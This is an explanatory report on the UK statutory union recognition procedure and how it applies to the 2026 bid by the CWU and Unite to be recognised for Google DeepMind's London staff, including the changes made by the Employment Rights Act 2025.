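# The statutory union recognition process at Google DeepMind in the UK

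## How a union gains recognition in Britain

An employer recognises a trade union when it accepts the union as the body that negotiates for a defined group of its workers, a process called collective bargaining. British employers can recognise a union voluntarily, and since 2000 a tribunal has also been able to order them to.

In May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them for the UK staff of Google DeepMind, its artificial intelligence laboratory. Many employees there object to the military use of their work. Google refused but offered talks, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that can order recognition. In the latest account of the bid, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*,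 published on 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote that the London staff would vote "soon". The article draws on a former researcher and two anonymous employees who support the union, and it mentions no CAC decision. A ballot cannot take place until the CAC has accepted the application and either the parties or the CAC have settled who may vote, so "soon" is best read as an expectation.

### Joining a union and having one recognised

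Any worker in Britain may join a union without the employer's permission, and the law forbids the employer to dismiss or punish anyone for doing so. Members get advice and can bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing, even if the employer has no dealings with the union. But membership alone does not oblige the employer to negotiate. A company with hundreds of union members can still set pay on its own and ignore the union's letters. Fortune (2026) reported that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union in May, although the CWU had members at DeepMind and had just held a vote among them.

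Recognition creates a duty to negotiate over a group of workers, which the law calls the bargaining unit. The union bargains for everyone in the unit, including researchers who never joined or who voted against it, and they do not have to join or pay a subscription. By Steinhorn's figures, the union at DeepMind would negotiate for 1,200 people in London.

Recognition also covers workers who never chose the union, so the law bases it on what the majority of the bargaining unit wants. A union's internal vote cannot establish this. In the CWU's vote at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid, but the voters were already union members, so the result is little evidence of what their colleagues want.

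An employer must negotiate with a recognised union but does not have to agree to its proposals. Google could recognise both unions, hold all the meetings the rules require and still reject every proposal.

### Three routes to recognition

Voluntary recognition is the oldest route and needs no statute. The employer and the union sign an agreement, which can cover any group of workers and any subjects. The disadvantage for the union is that the employer can generally end the agreement, because British law presumes that collective agreements are not enforceable contracts.

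The next route starts with a formal written request under Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which sets out the statutory recognition procedure. The employer may agree to recognise the union at once, after talks, or while the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) is handling an application. The Schedule calls the result an "agreement for recognition". The CAC's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to applications received from 30 October 2026, says it is sometimes called "semi-voluntary recognition". The law gives this agreement more support than a purely private one. If the two sides cannot agree on how to conduct their negotiations, either may ask the CAC to specify a method, and the employer cannot end the agreement during its first three years.

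Statutory recognition does not require the employer's consent. The CAC declares that the union is entitled to bargain over pay, hours and holidays on behalf of the bargaining unit. The parties may then agree a method of collective bargaining. If they do not, the CAC specifies one, which is legally enforceable unless the parties agree otherwise.

Press coverage of the DeepMind bid tends to treat the first two routes as one. In AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a company spokesperson said that DeepMind had declined "voluntary recognition" but had offered to meet the unions through the conciliation service Acas, "which is a standard next step". Such talks are standard under Schedule A1, and Reuters likewise described them as a stage that could lead to a CAC application. If the talks had succeeded, the unions would have gained an agreement for recognition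 and the legal support that comes with it.

Google can still reach an agreement with the union. Under Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) guidance, the two sides can then jointly stop the case before the CAC declares the union recognised or, if there is to be a ballot, before the end of the notice period that precedes it. A union that applies to the CAC is therefore putting pressure on the employer to settle as well as asking a tribunal to rule.

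### Why Parliament created the statutory route

For most of the twentieth century, unions had no statutory route to recognition and relied on persuasion and industrial strength. Parliament tried two short-lived statutory schemes in the 1970s. Under the second, in the Employment Protection Act 1975, a union could take a recognition dispute to Acas, which would look into the workers' opinions and decide whether to recommend recognition.

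Employers could defeat that scheme by refusing to cooperate, as the dispute at Grunwick, a film-processing firm in north London, showed. During a strike, Grunwick refused to give Acas the names and addresses of the staff who were still working. Acas consulted the workers it could reach and recommended recognition, but the House of Lords held the recommendation void because Acas had not found out what the remaining workers thought. Parliament repealed the scheme in 1980, and for the next two decades no law obliged a British employer to recognise a union, even if every worker had joined it. In that period, some companies withdrew recognition they had granted earlier.

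The Labour government elected in 1997 proposed in its 1998 white paper, *Fairness at Work*, that a union should win recognition where a majority of the relevant workers wanted it. The Employment Relations Act 1999 carried out the proposal by adding Schedule A1 to the 1992 Act, and the procedure took effect in June 2000. As a compromise with employers, it excludes the smallest firms and gives the two sides repeated chances to agree before the tribunal decides anything.

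The Schedule also lets the CAC counter the tactic that worked at Grunwick. An employer must now send the CAC a list of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit. If it doesn't, the CAC can order it to comply, and if it disobeys, the CAC can declare the union recognised. Parliament has since amended the Schedule, most recently through the Employment Rights Act 2025, which eased several of the conditions a union must meet.

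### The tribunal and the conciliator

Two public bodies appear throughout the procedure, and only the CAC can decide anything.

Recognition cases make up the vast majority of the CAC's work, though it also deals with matters such as the disclosure of information for bargaining. Each application is handled by a panel of three, made up of a chair (usually one of the CAC's deputy chairs), a member with experience of representing employers and a member with experience of representing workers. An official called the case manager deals with the parties from day to day and makes enquiries for the panel, but the panel makes the decisions, most of them on written submissions. Hearings are generally public, and the panel expects to finish them within a day. Neither side has to hire a lawyer, and the CAC charges no fee, though the parties split the cost of any ballot equally.

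The panel can accept or reject the application, define the bargaining unit, set the terms on which the union may meet the staff, and order a ballot. At the end of the case, it can declare the union recognised or refuse to. It cannot open a case itself, and it works from the evidence the parties submit. In a recognition case, it decides who must negotiate but leaves them to reach their own agreement, including on pay.

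Applying to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) does not guarantee recognition. In *Recognition Decision* (2026), the CAC declared on 1 June that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge. The union had applied just over a year earlier, in May 2025, to represent all permanent staff there except managers. The case began under older rules and concerned a single shop, so it is a poor guide to the outcome at DeepMind, but it involved one of the same unions and another large American technology company.

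Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, is a publicly funded body that helps employers and unions reach agreements. In a recognition dispute, it can bring the sides together, carry proposals between them and suggest terms, but it cannot impose an outcome or rule on who is right. It may get involved before the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee, as it did at DeepMind, or later, if the Committee suggests that the parties seek its help.

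Acas and the CAC also treat confidential information differently. The CAC has its own duty to help the parties agree, and its staff may talk informally with either side. But if one side tells the panel a key fact in confidence and the case goes to a contested decision, the panel may have to disclose that fact so the other side can challenge it. Acas does not tell the CAC what it hears in confidence. An employer considering a concession it would not want to defend at a hearing therefore has good reason to raise it with Acas.

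Under Schedule A1, a union cannot take its request to the CAC if it rejects or ignores an employer's timely proposal to involve Acas. The CWU and Unite therefore had a strong reason to accept Google's offer of talks through Acas, whatever they expected to come of it.

### The unions and the employer

The CWU is best known for representing postal and telecommunications workers. Its members at DeepMind belong to a branch called United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), which organises people across the technology industry. The CWU is acting jointly with Unite, one of the largest unions in the country, which has members in many industries, from manufacturing to transport.

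The employer, Google DeepMind, began in London in 2010 as an independent company called DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. It develops the Gemini models. Published figures for its London staff vary. The Communication Workers Union, in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), wrote of "over 1,000 workers", Fortune reported about 1,000, and Steinhorn gave a figure of 1,200 six months later. None of these figures is a count of the bargaining unit as the law defines it. The exact number will matter because the procedure depends on percentages of that unit.

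A union has to send its recognition request to the company that employs the workers, and "Google DeepMind" is the name of a laboratory. The available evidence suggests that the employer is Google UK Limited, Google's main British subsidiary. When the unions' letter arrived in May, Google's statement to Fortune named "Google UK" as the recipient. The Employment Tribunals' *Ms E May v Google UK Limited TA Deepmind* (2020) lists the respondent to a worker's claim as Google UK Limited, trading as ("TA") DeepMind. The claimant withdrew, so the tribunal did not have to rule on who employed her.

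Other documents show that the unions regard Google UK Limited as the employer of Google's British staff in general. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names the company as the employer in an earlier application by the same two unions. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also names it as the employer, and in it Unite and the CWU ask staff to back bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. A current DeepMind employment contract would be better evidence, but this evidence is consistent, and Google UK Limited is very probably the employer.

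If so, the unions are seeking recognition for a minority of Google UK's workforce. Google UK had an average of 7,029 staff in 2024, according to UKTN's *Hundreds of jobs cut at Google UK, accounts reveal* (2025), so a DeepMind group of 1,000 to 1,200 would be roughly one in six or seven of them. The parties, or the CAC, will therefore have to draw the line between DeepMind and the rest of Google UK carefully.

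### The order of the procedure

An application that runs its full course goes through these steps:

1. The union sends the employer a written request that identifies the bargaining unit.
2. The employer agrees, refuses, fails to reply or offers to negotiate, with or without help from Acas.
3. If no agreement on recognition results, the union applies to the CAC.
4. The CAC decides whether to accept the application.
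5. The parties agree the bargaining unit, or the CAC decides it. If the union has asked to meet the workers, the terms of access are settled in the same way.
6. The CAC either declares the union recognised on the strength of its membership or holds a ballot and declares the result.
7. If the union wins, the parties agree a method of collective bargaining, or the CAC specifies one.

The DeepMind unions completed the third step when they applied on 12 November. The fourth step, acceptance, would let the case proceed but would not give the unions any right to bargain. It would also carry a risk for them, because the CAC cannot accept another application from the same union for substantially the same unit within three years of accepting the first.

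## The first Google UK campaign and the change in the law, 2024 to 2026

The unions now seeking recognition at DeepMind first campaigned for it across all of Google UK. Unite and UTAW, the CWU's technology branch, launched that campaign in August 2024, according to Unite. In Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, the organisers cited the mass layoffs of 2023, when Google cut about 12,000 jobs worldwide, and the reorganisations that followed. They also raised concerns about pay, disciplinary and grievance procedures, and GRAD, the company's appraisal system. Their stated concerns did not include weapons. Google employees ran the campaign with help from officials of both unions.

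Google already had a staff body, the Googler Forum. The organisers argued that employees needed a voice independent of management, and that in Britain only a trade union could provide one. The second claim is a little too strong, because employees can in some circumstances elect non-union representatives whom the employer must inform and consult. But only an independent union can apply to the CAC for the right to negotiate.

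### The petition

The campaign's main tool was a petition for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. At that time a union had to show the CAC that a majority of the bargaining unit would probably favour recognition, and signatures were standard evidence. The unions aimed the petition mainly at people who had not joined, since members already counted as supporters. Unite the Union promised signatories that Google would not receive their names and that only the CAC or Acas would check the names. The unions also asked members of both to say so, to avoid double counting.

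Google UK had about 7,000 employees in 2024, so a bid for the whole company would have needed about 700 members and evidence of support from more than 3,500 people. A bid for one part of the company would have needed far fewer. The organisers' list of common questions includes one about the "bargaining units in Google", in the plural, so they may have considered this.

Another question on the list was whether recognition for pay, hours and holidays was too limiting, which was a fair question given the complaints that had started the campaign. Statutory bargaining would have covered pay, but it would not have given the union a right to negotiate over the appraisal system or the reorganisation of a department. Recognition would have given staff some say in layoffs, because an employer must consult a recognised union about collective redundancies, according to a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

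### Why DeepMind staff joined

In February 2025 Google removed from its website a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The company had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post that introduced the new principles. He and his co-author argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

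The Communication Workers Union (CWU) traces the union drive at DeepMind to Google's decision to drop the pledge. The union has an interest in presenting its campaign as a matter of principle, but the timing fits its account. Press reports in April 2025 said about 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU, and according to Fortune, the staff asked Google to restore the pledge when they wrote to it in May 2026. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had already signed a letter in May 2024, nine months before the pledge was dropped, calling on the company to end its military contracts. Dropping the pledge probably turned an existing complaint into a reason to join a union.

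### The application of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee listed an application by Unite and the CWU concerning Google UK Limited. Before applying, a union must give the employer ten working days to answer its request for recognition, so if the unions followed the procedure, Google had their request by the first week of November.

The public record does not show what became of this application. In April 2026 the CAC's page for the case still held a single document, on the application's progress, with no decision to accept or reject the application and no notice of withdrawal. The page also gave no bargaining unit, so it is unclear whether the unions were seeking recognition for all of Google UK, for DeepMind or for some other group.

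Google UK still had no recognised union in May 2026. The most likely explanation is that the application was withdrawn before the CAC accepted it. A CAC panel has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, although it can extend the period, and the CAC publishes its decisions. After more than four months, there would normally be some public record of an accepted application.

The unions would also have had a good reason to withdraw. The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law on 17 December, less than four weeks after the listing, and from April they would no longer have to show that a majority of workers would probably support recognition. This reason is inferred from the dates, and neither union is known to have given it.

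The outcome of the 2025 application matters for the present bid because there is a three-year bar on repeat applications after the CAC accepts one or the union loses a ballot. If the CAC had accepted the 2025 application for a unit much like the one at DeepMind, it would have to refuse the new one. An application that the CAC rejects, or that the union withdraws before acceptance, does not trigger the bar. Unite and the CWU know how their case ended, and it would have been odd for them to spend half of 2026 on a bid that the CAC was bound to refuse, so the bar probably does not apply.

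### What a union had to prove before April 2026

Before the CAC could accept the unions' 2025 application, union members had to make up at least 10% of the bargaining unit, and the CAC had to find that a majority of the unit would be likely to favour recognition. If the case then went to a ballot, recognition needed the support of a majority of those voting and at least 40% of all workers in the unit. The CAC's older *Part I Guide for the Parties* (2017) sets out both ballot requirements.

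The likely-majority test was meant to keep out applications that would fail in a ballot anyway. Its drawback was that a union had to produce evidence of majority support long before the ballot stage, when it first gained a legal right to meet the workers on the employer's premises. Until then, it had to find them outside work, or through colleagues who had already joined, and persuade them to sign something.

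The 40% rule dated from the 1998 white paper and was meant to stop a committed minority from deciding for colleagues who had not voted. It mattered only when turnout fell below 80%, because above that level any majority of the votes is also more than 40% of the unit. On a lower turnout, not voting could have the same effect as voting against. If 60% of the unit voted, a union that won 65% of the votes would still have lost.

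Unions won recognition under these rules. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), unions gained recognition without a ballot in 16 cases in the year to March 2026, and 19 other cases ended in voluntary agreements. The CAC held 11 ballots. But few unions applied. The CAC received 76 recognition applications that year, up from 63 the year before, and had registered only about 1,500 in 25 years, an average of 60 a year for all of Great Britain.

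Most recognition has always been voluntary, with the statutory route as a slower fallback. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* calls the procedural obstacles "one factor" in the low reach of unions in the private sector, where around 12% of workers are members and around 20% are covered by collective agreements. That seems right, since the law changed little between 2000 and 2025 and union membership also fell for other reasons, including the decline of the industries in which unions were strongest.

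### Amazon in Coventry

The best-known case under the old rules is the campaign by GMB, a large general union, at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry. Workers there held the first formal strike at an Amazon site in Britain in January 2023, over pay. That spring GMB applied to the CAC for recognition.

GMB had put the workforce at about 1,400, while Amazon put it at about 2,700. The union withdrew its application in June 2023 and accused Amazon of hiring more than 1,000 extra workers to defeat it. Amazon denied this and said it recruited all year to meet demand.

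Whatever Amazon's motive, hiring more workers reduced the union's share of the workforce. Seven hundred members are half of a workforce of 1,400 but only about a quarter of one of 2,700. The old rules had no fixed date for counting the workforce, so each new recruit raised the number of supporters the union needed. In a warehouse with high staff turnover, the workforce could also change a lot between the application and the vote.

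GMB could apply again because it had withdrawn its earlier application before the CAC accepted it. The CAC accepted the new application in April 2024 and held a ballot in July. About 2,600 of some 3,000 eligible workers voted, and 49.5% of those who voted supported recognition. GMB said it lost by 28 votes. A majority would have allowed it to oblige Amazon to negotiate, according to mind HR's *United Kingdom*. Because of the three-year bar, GMB cannot apply again for substantially the same unit until July 2027.

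Only some of the 2025 Act's changes would have helped GMB at Coventry, although people often cite the case as an argument for the Act. The 40% rule did not defeat the union, because about 43% of the unit voted in favour, on a turnout above 80%. GMB lost because it did not win a majority of the votes cast, which a simple-majority rule would still have required.

A fixed date for counting the workforce might have helped GMB in 2023, depending on when the extra workers arrived. If Amazon hired them after the CAC received the application, they would not have been counted. If they already worked there, GMB had underestimated the workforce, and the new rule would not have helped.

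### What the 2025 Act changed, and when

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made its changes to recognition in two main stages, on 6 April and 30 October 2026.

| Rule | Before 6 April 2026 | From 6 April 2026 | From 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union membership needed for acceptance | 10% of the unit | 10% of the unit | 10% of the unit |
| Evidence that a majority would probably favour recognition | Required | Not required | Not required |
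| Result needed in a ballot | Majority of votes, equal to at least 40% of the unit | Majority of votes | Majority of votes |
| Workers who count | Those in the unit at the time of each check or ballot | Those in the unit at the time of each check or ballot | Those in the unit on application day who have not left |
| Start of the union's right to meet workers on site during a case | Ballot stage | Ballot stage | Acceptance |

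In February, the CAC explained the April changes to unions and employers in a notice, *Upcoming changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Unions would no longer have to collect petitions or similar evidence. The petition that Unite and UTAW had circulated at Google UK therefore lost its main legal purpose, though organisers can still use signatures to see where they have support.

The April changes also closed a loophole. The CAC must normally reject an application if another union already has a bargaining agreement that covers even one worker in the unit. An employer could therefore block a request by quickly signing an agreement with a friendly staff association. Boots, the pharmacy chain, reached such an agreement in 2012, after the Pharmacists' Defence Association Union had asked it for recognition, and the union did not win recognition until 2019. Since 6 April, an agreement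 that an employer makes with a non-independent union after receiving a request no longer blocks an independent union that applies promptly.

Under the main October change, the CAC bases the electorate on the workforce as it stood on application day, the day it receives the application, and people who join later do not count. *Trade Union Recognition*, by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions, presents this as a limit on an employer's ability to dilute union membership through recruitment. But an employer can still recruit between the union's request and application day, a period of at least ten working days, and much longer if the two sides negotiate first. At DeepMind, that period lasted about six months.

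The other October changes to the recognition procedure allow a union to meet the workers earlier in the process. They also allow either side to complain earlier about unfair practices, such as threats, bribes or undue influence intended to affect the outcome.

A new right of access came alongside these, and it does not depend on a recognition bid. Any independent union can now ask an employer for access to a workplace to recruit and organise, and the CAC can impose terms if the two sides cannot agree. Google was quick to accept this, and by 2 November it had agreed to let Prospect, a union with many members in science and engineering, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Access does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

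A further change, electronic and workplace voting in recognition ballots, is due in 2027, according to the government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026).

### The power to lower the 10% test

Since April 2026, the Act has also allowed ministers to lower the 10% membership test to any figure down to 2%. Lewis Silkin advised employers that nobody yet knew when, or whether, ministers would do so. Some summaries, however, describe the reduction as settled. Rowlands, Bracebridge and colleagues (2026), for example, told their law firm's clients in *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* that regulations "will" lower the threshold.

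The more careful reading has been right so far. In a written answer on 26 February 2026, Kate Dearden, a business minister, told Parliament that the government intended to consult on the figure "later this year" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Union Recognition*, 2026). Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that the 10% test stays in place until ministers make new regulations.

The government does not appear to have changed the 10% membership threshold. The Central Arbitration Committee still gives the figure as 10% in its guidance for applications received from 30 October. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) logs changes to the official timetable up to 22 October, and no entry mentions the threshold. There is also no sign that the consultation had opened by early December. The DeepMind unions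 therefore have to meet the 10% test.

### The arguments over the new rules

The government argued that the old procedure was too hard to use. Its *Consultation on the revised Code of Practice on access and unfair practices* said that the changes would make the process clearer and give workers more opportunity to organise. Unions criticised the old procedure more sharply. In *Changes to trade union recognition thresholds welcomed*, Community, a union with members in steel and other industries, objected to a rule that counted people who had chosen not to vote, which few other British votes do.

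Unions also argue that recognition benefits staff and companies. Thompsons cites an official estimate that average pay is 4.9% higher in unionised workplaces. *Union access means better workplaces* (2026), by the TUC, the federation of British unions, points to successful companies that recognise unions, such as Airbus, Rolls-Royce and Tesco. Neither argument is strong evidence for changing the procedure. Unionised workplaces differ from others in size, industry and the age of their staff, and large manufacturers often recognised unions decades ago for reasons that had little to do with how well they were doing. The better argument is that if most of those who vote want a union to negotiate for them, the employer should not be able to use the procedure to prevent it.

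Employers respond that, without the 40% rule, a small minority can bring in a union that will negotiate for everyone. If 30% of a unit votes, the support of just over 15% of its workers is enough. The usual reply is that the others were free to vote, and that councillors and MPs are elected without any such threshold. The employer can also encourage its staff to vote. The Coventry ballot suggests that turnout can be high when both sides campaign hard, though one ballot cannot show that it usually will be.

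Employers also object to the removal of the likely-majority test. A union backed by one worker in ten can now start a case that takes up management time and may end in a ballot, with the employer paying half the cost. Rowlands and colleagues expected the changes, taken together, to make applications "more difficult to resist". The CAC expects more applications and has recruited extra case managers.

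A union whose application is accepted still needs majority support to win recognition. If it applies too early, it risks losing the ballot and being barred from applying again for three years. That risk should deter most weak applications while the membership threshold stays at 10%. The employers' objection would be stronger at 2%, when 20 members in a unit of 1,000 would be enough.

Another worry was that the new rules on unfair practices would expose ordinary management to legal challenge, since a company must still appraise and discipline staff while a case is running. Ministers partly addressed this. *Employment Rights Act* (Chapman, 2026) explains that under the revised code of practice, routine action such as a performance review will not generally be unfair, and the main question is whether the employer intended to disrupt the recognition process.

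On the pace of change, the government replied that it had staggered the reforms to give businesses time to prepare, as it had promised in its *Implementing the Employment Rights Bill roadmap* of July 2025. Employers had months of notice of the April changes. They had less notice of the October changes, because the government published its final proposals for the access rules and the revised code on 6 July, less than four months before they took effect.

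The fixed electorate is harder to defend as fair, because it leaves out people whom the result will bind. Someone who joins the day after the application has no vote on a union that may negotiate their pay for years. More people are left out the longer the case lasts and the faster the employer hires, and an AI laboratory may hire quickly. The argument for the rule is that any later date would let the employer change the electorate during the contest by hiring. Workers can also apply to end a union's recognition after three years, so newcomers are not bound permanently. At DeepMind the fixed date is 12 November 2026, less than two weeks after the rule came into force.

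## The May 2026 request, Google's refusal and the talks

On 5 May 2026, a month after the first of the new rules took effect, the CWU and Unite wrote to Google asking it to recognise them for DeepMind's UK staff. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, wrote that he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure" would not be necessary, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The unions gave management ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks. After that, they would begin the legal process.

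The request covered roughly 1,000 people attached to DeepMind's London office. The recipient is less certain. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* named Debbie Weinstein, whom it called the UK managing director, as the addressee, but the more detailed reports from that week don't name one. A Google UK executive would be the natural recipient, since Google UK Limited is very probably the employer.

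### The demands behind the request

The CWU announced the staff's demands the same day. Staff wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds.

It is unclear whether the letter contained these demands. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) takes them from a CWU statement, and the sentences Computer Weekly quoted from the letter mention none of them. In its reply, Google referred only to bargaining over pay, hours and holiday. Whether recognition could cover the ethical demands is a separate legal question.

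A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that the union would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation. This aim got much less attention than the other demands, but it is much closer to ordinary union business and might appeal to colleagues who have no strong view on military contracts.

The request came days after Google agreed, in the last week of April, to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Fortune). More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the deal. Staff also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that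 managers had repeatedly described the Israeli military's use of their work as administrative. The employee thought this was no defence, because administrative help still made the military's operations cheaper and faster.

The organising at DeepMind was already at least a year old at the time of the Pentagon deal, and the CWU's members there had probably voted on the union bid before the Pentagon announced its agreements with Google and six other companies on 1 May. Much of the coverage still presented the bid as a response to the deal. The deal probably does explain the publicity and perhaps the timing.

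Nolan described the bid as an attempt to form the world's first union at a frontier AI laboratory (one that builds the most advanced models). DeepMind staff already belonged to a union, so "first recognised union" would be more accurate.

### The 98% vote

In its publicity, the CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. Several headlines presented this as a vote to unionise by "Google AI workers" or "DeepMind workers". Google responded on 5 May: "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize."

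Both statements were accurate. The CWU had asked its own members whether to seek recognition, and nobody had asked the staff as a whole whether they wanted a union. Nolan later updated her article with Google's statement and more detail on how the vote had worked, but the headline still describes it as a vote to unionise.

The CWU reported the 98% result without the turnout or the number of votes, which makes it hard to interpret. A year earlier, press reports said about 300 London staff were seeking to join. If all 300 had joined and voted, 98% would be 294 people, or 29% of a staff of 1,000. The membership may have grown since then. In its statement of 20 May, the CWU wrote of "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees joining in the previous months, but gave no figure. It also described a "unionisation drive among over 1,000 workers", but that was the size of the London staff, not the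 union's membership.

The date of the vote is also uncertain. On 20 May the union said it took place "earlier this month", but *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026) dated it to April. April is more likely, because the letter went out on 5 May and, with a weekend and a bank holiday, 1 May was the only earlier working day that month. A vote that opened in April and closed at the start of May would fit both accounts.

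The unions did not need a vote to request recognition. An employer has to answer a request even if the union has consulted nobody, and the CAC looks at membership only when the union applies to it. The vote did, however, show Google that the members supported their officials, and it gave the campaign a figure for the press.

### What a valid request must contain

According to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a request under Schedule A1 must be in writing, clearly identify the union and the bargaining unit, and state that the union is making it under the Schedule. The CAC also advises unions to send the request in a way that lets them prove when it arrived, because the time limits run from that day.

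A formal request must mention the Schedule, which distinguishes it from an ordinary letter asking for recognition. An employer can ignore an ordinary letter indefinitely, but if it ignores a formal request, the union can apply to the CAC after ten working days.

The unions' letter was very probably a formal request, although its full text is not public. Chadfield referred to the statutory procedure in it, the ten-working-day limit matches the one in the Schedule, and Google replied in the Schedule's terms of pay, hours and holiday. Unions commonly use "voluntary recognition", the CWU's phrase for its aim, for any agreement reached without an order from the CAC, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the approach was purely private. If the letter had left out the reference to the Schedule, the unions would have had to write again before they could apply to the CAC.

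The wording of the union's request matters later because an application to the CAC should describe the bargaining unit in exactly the same words, unless the employer has agreed to a different unit in the meantime. Public descriptions of the DeepMind unit vary. Google referred to "Google DeepMind UK employees", while Nolan and Computer Weekly wrote of staff tied to the London office. These may be the same people, but someone who works for DeepMind from home in Edinburgh, for example, could fit one description but not the other.

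### How an employer can answer

An employer that receives a valid request can agree to it, refuse it, ignore it, or decline it while offering to negotiate. Its choice determines how soon the union can go to the CAC. The dates below assume that Google received the request on 5 May.

| Employer's answer | What the union can do next | First day the DeepMind unions could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Start bargaining as the recognised union | No application needed |
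| Refuses, or does not reply | Apply once the ten working days have passed | 20 May |
| Declines but offers to negotiate | Negotiate for 20 more working days, or longer if both sides agree, then apply if there is no agreement | 18 June |
| Declines, offers to negotiate and proposes help from Acas in time | Accept the proposal within ten working days, then negotiate and apply as above; a union that rejects it cannot apply | 18 June, if the unions accept |

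The union can apply only after the ten working days end, whether the employer refuses sooner or doesn't reply.

An offer to negotiate gains the employer about four weeks and commits it to very little. The CAC's guidance sets no standard for these negotiations, such as how many meetings there should be, who should attend or whether the employer must make its own proposal. An employer could therefore make the offer purely to delay an application. It could also make it in good faith, because ten working days is a short time for a large company to settle who is covered and how bargaining would work.

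The arrangement also has some advantages for unions, which lose only time if the talks fail. They get a meeting with an employer that might otherwise have refused one, and they may learn its objections before they have to argue against them in front of a panel.

### Google's answer on the last day

The ten working days start the day after the employer receives the request. Google received the request on Tuesday 5 May, so the period ran from 6 May to Tuesday 19 May. The CWU dated Google's letter to 19 May, so Google answered on the last day of the period.

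The deadline depends on when Google received the letter, and Google said on 5 May only that it had "recently" received it. If the letter had arrived on Friday 1 May, the ten working days would have ended on 18 May, Google's answer would have been a day late, and the unions could have applied to the CAC at once. But three accounts published that week date the request to 5 May, and neither union is known to have called the reply late.

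The negotiation period began on 20 May. Its twentieth working day, allowing for the bank holiday on 25 May, was Wednesday 17 June. The two sides could agree to extend the period for as long as they liked.

Google's letter to Chadfield, which the CWU said came from DeepMind's senior leadership, rejected voluntary recognition and offered discussions through Acas. Both sides made this public on 20 May, but with different emphasis. Google's spokesperson began with the refusal, called the Acas offer a standard step and told Reuters that the company valued the "constructive and direct dialogue" it had with employees. Google was signalling with the word "direct" that it still preferred to deal with staff itself and not through a union, a preference that large technology companies commonly express.

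The CWU announced the same letter under a headline about workers entering recognition talks, and called the talks a historic first. It mentioned the refusal only in the fourth paragraph. AFP quoted a CWU spokesperson welcoming management's offer to "engage us in discussions over workplace union recognition". The union had some reason to be pleased, because a company with no recognised union in Britain had agreed to discuss recognition with two unions. But Google had promised only to meet. Reuters gave the more practical reading that the offer delayed a process that could force recognition on the company.

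The CWU also expected the discussions to lead to "a formal ballot of staff in the coming months", and an email to staff said that the talks might lead to one. Google and the unions could have agreed in the talks to hold a ballot privately and accept the result. Otherwise, there could be a ballot only if the talks failed and the CAC ordered one. No ballot had taken place by the start of December.

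### Why the offer of Acas talks mattered

Google's offer to involve Acas put the unions under more pressure than a plain offer to negotiate would have. If an employer says it is willing to negotiate and, within ten working days, proposes asking Acas for help, the union has ten working days to accept. A union that rejects the proposal or lets the time run out cannot take that request to the CAC, and would presumably have to make a new one.

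Google offered to talk and proposed involving Acas in the same letter, so the unions had until 3 June to accept. The CWU welcomed the offer the next day.

The rule protects employers from a union that treats the request as a formality and wants to get to the tribunal as fast as possible. The union only has to accept Acas's involvement, not its suggestions, and it may apply to the tribunal as soon as the negotiation period ends. The rule protects only employers that propose involving Acas, so any well-advised company has a reason to do so. Google's offer is therefore weak evidence of how it felt about recognition.

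### The first meeting

WIRED described the first meeting in early July. The union complained that senior managers had not attended. Google replied that the right people had been there, and that the two sides first needed to define the group of workers the unions would represent.

The procedure did not require any particular manager to attend, so the union was questioning how seriously Google took the talks. The concern was reasonable, because a meeting cannot produce recognition if nobody there has the authority to agree to it, and the original negotiation period had already ended by early July. But a first meeting rarely settles anything, and the people who know how DeepMind's staff are organised are more likely to work in human resources or legal than in senior leadership.

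Google also had a point that its answer on recognition might depend on whether the bargaining unit covered researchers alone, everyone in the London office, or some mixture that included managers and staff who also work for other parts of Google. The unions could reply that their request already had to identify a bargaining unit, so Google had a definite proposal to accept or reject. They were at a disadvantage in discussing the details, because Google knew exactly who worked for DeepMind and in what role, while the unions knew their own members and had to estimate the rest. An employer doesn't have to give a union figures on the workforce until the CAC has accepted an application.

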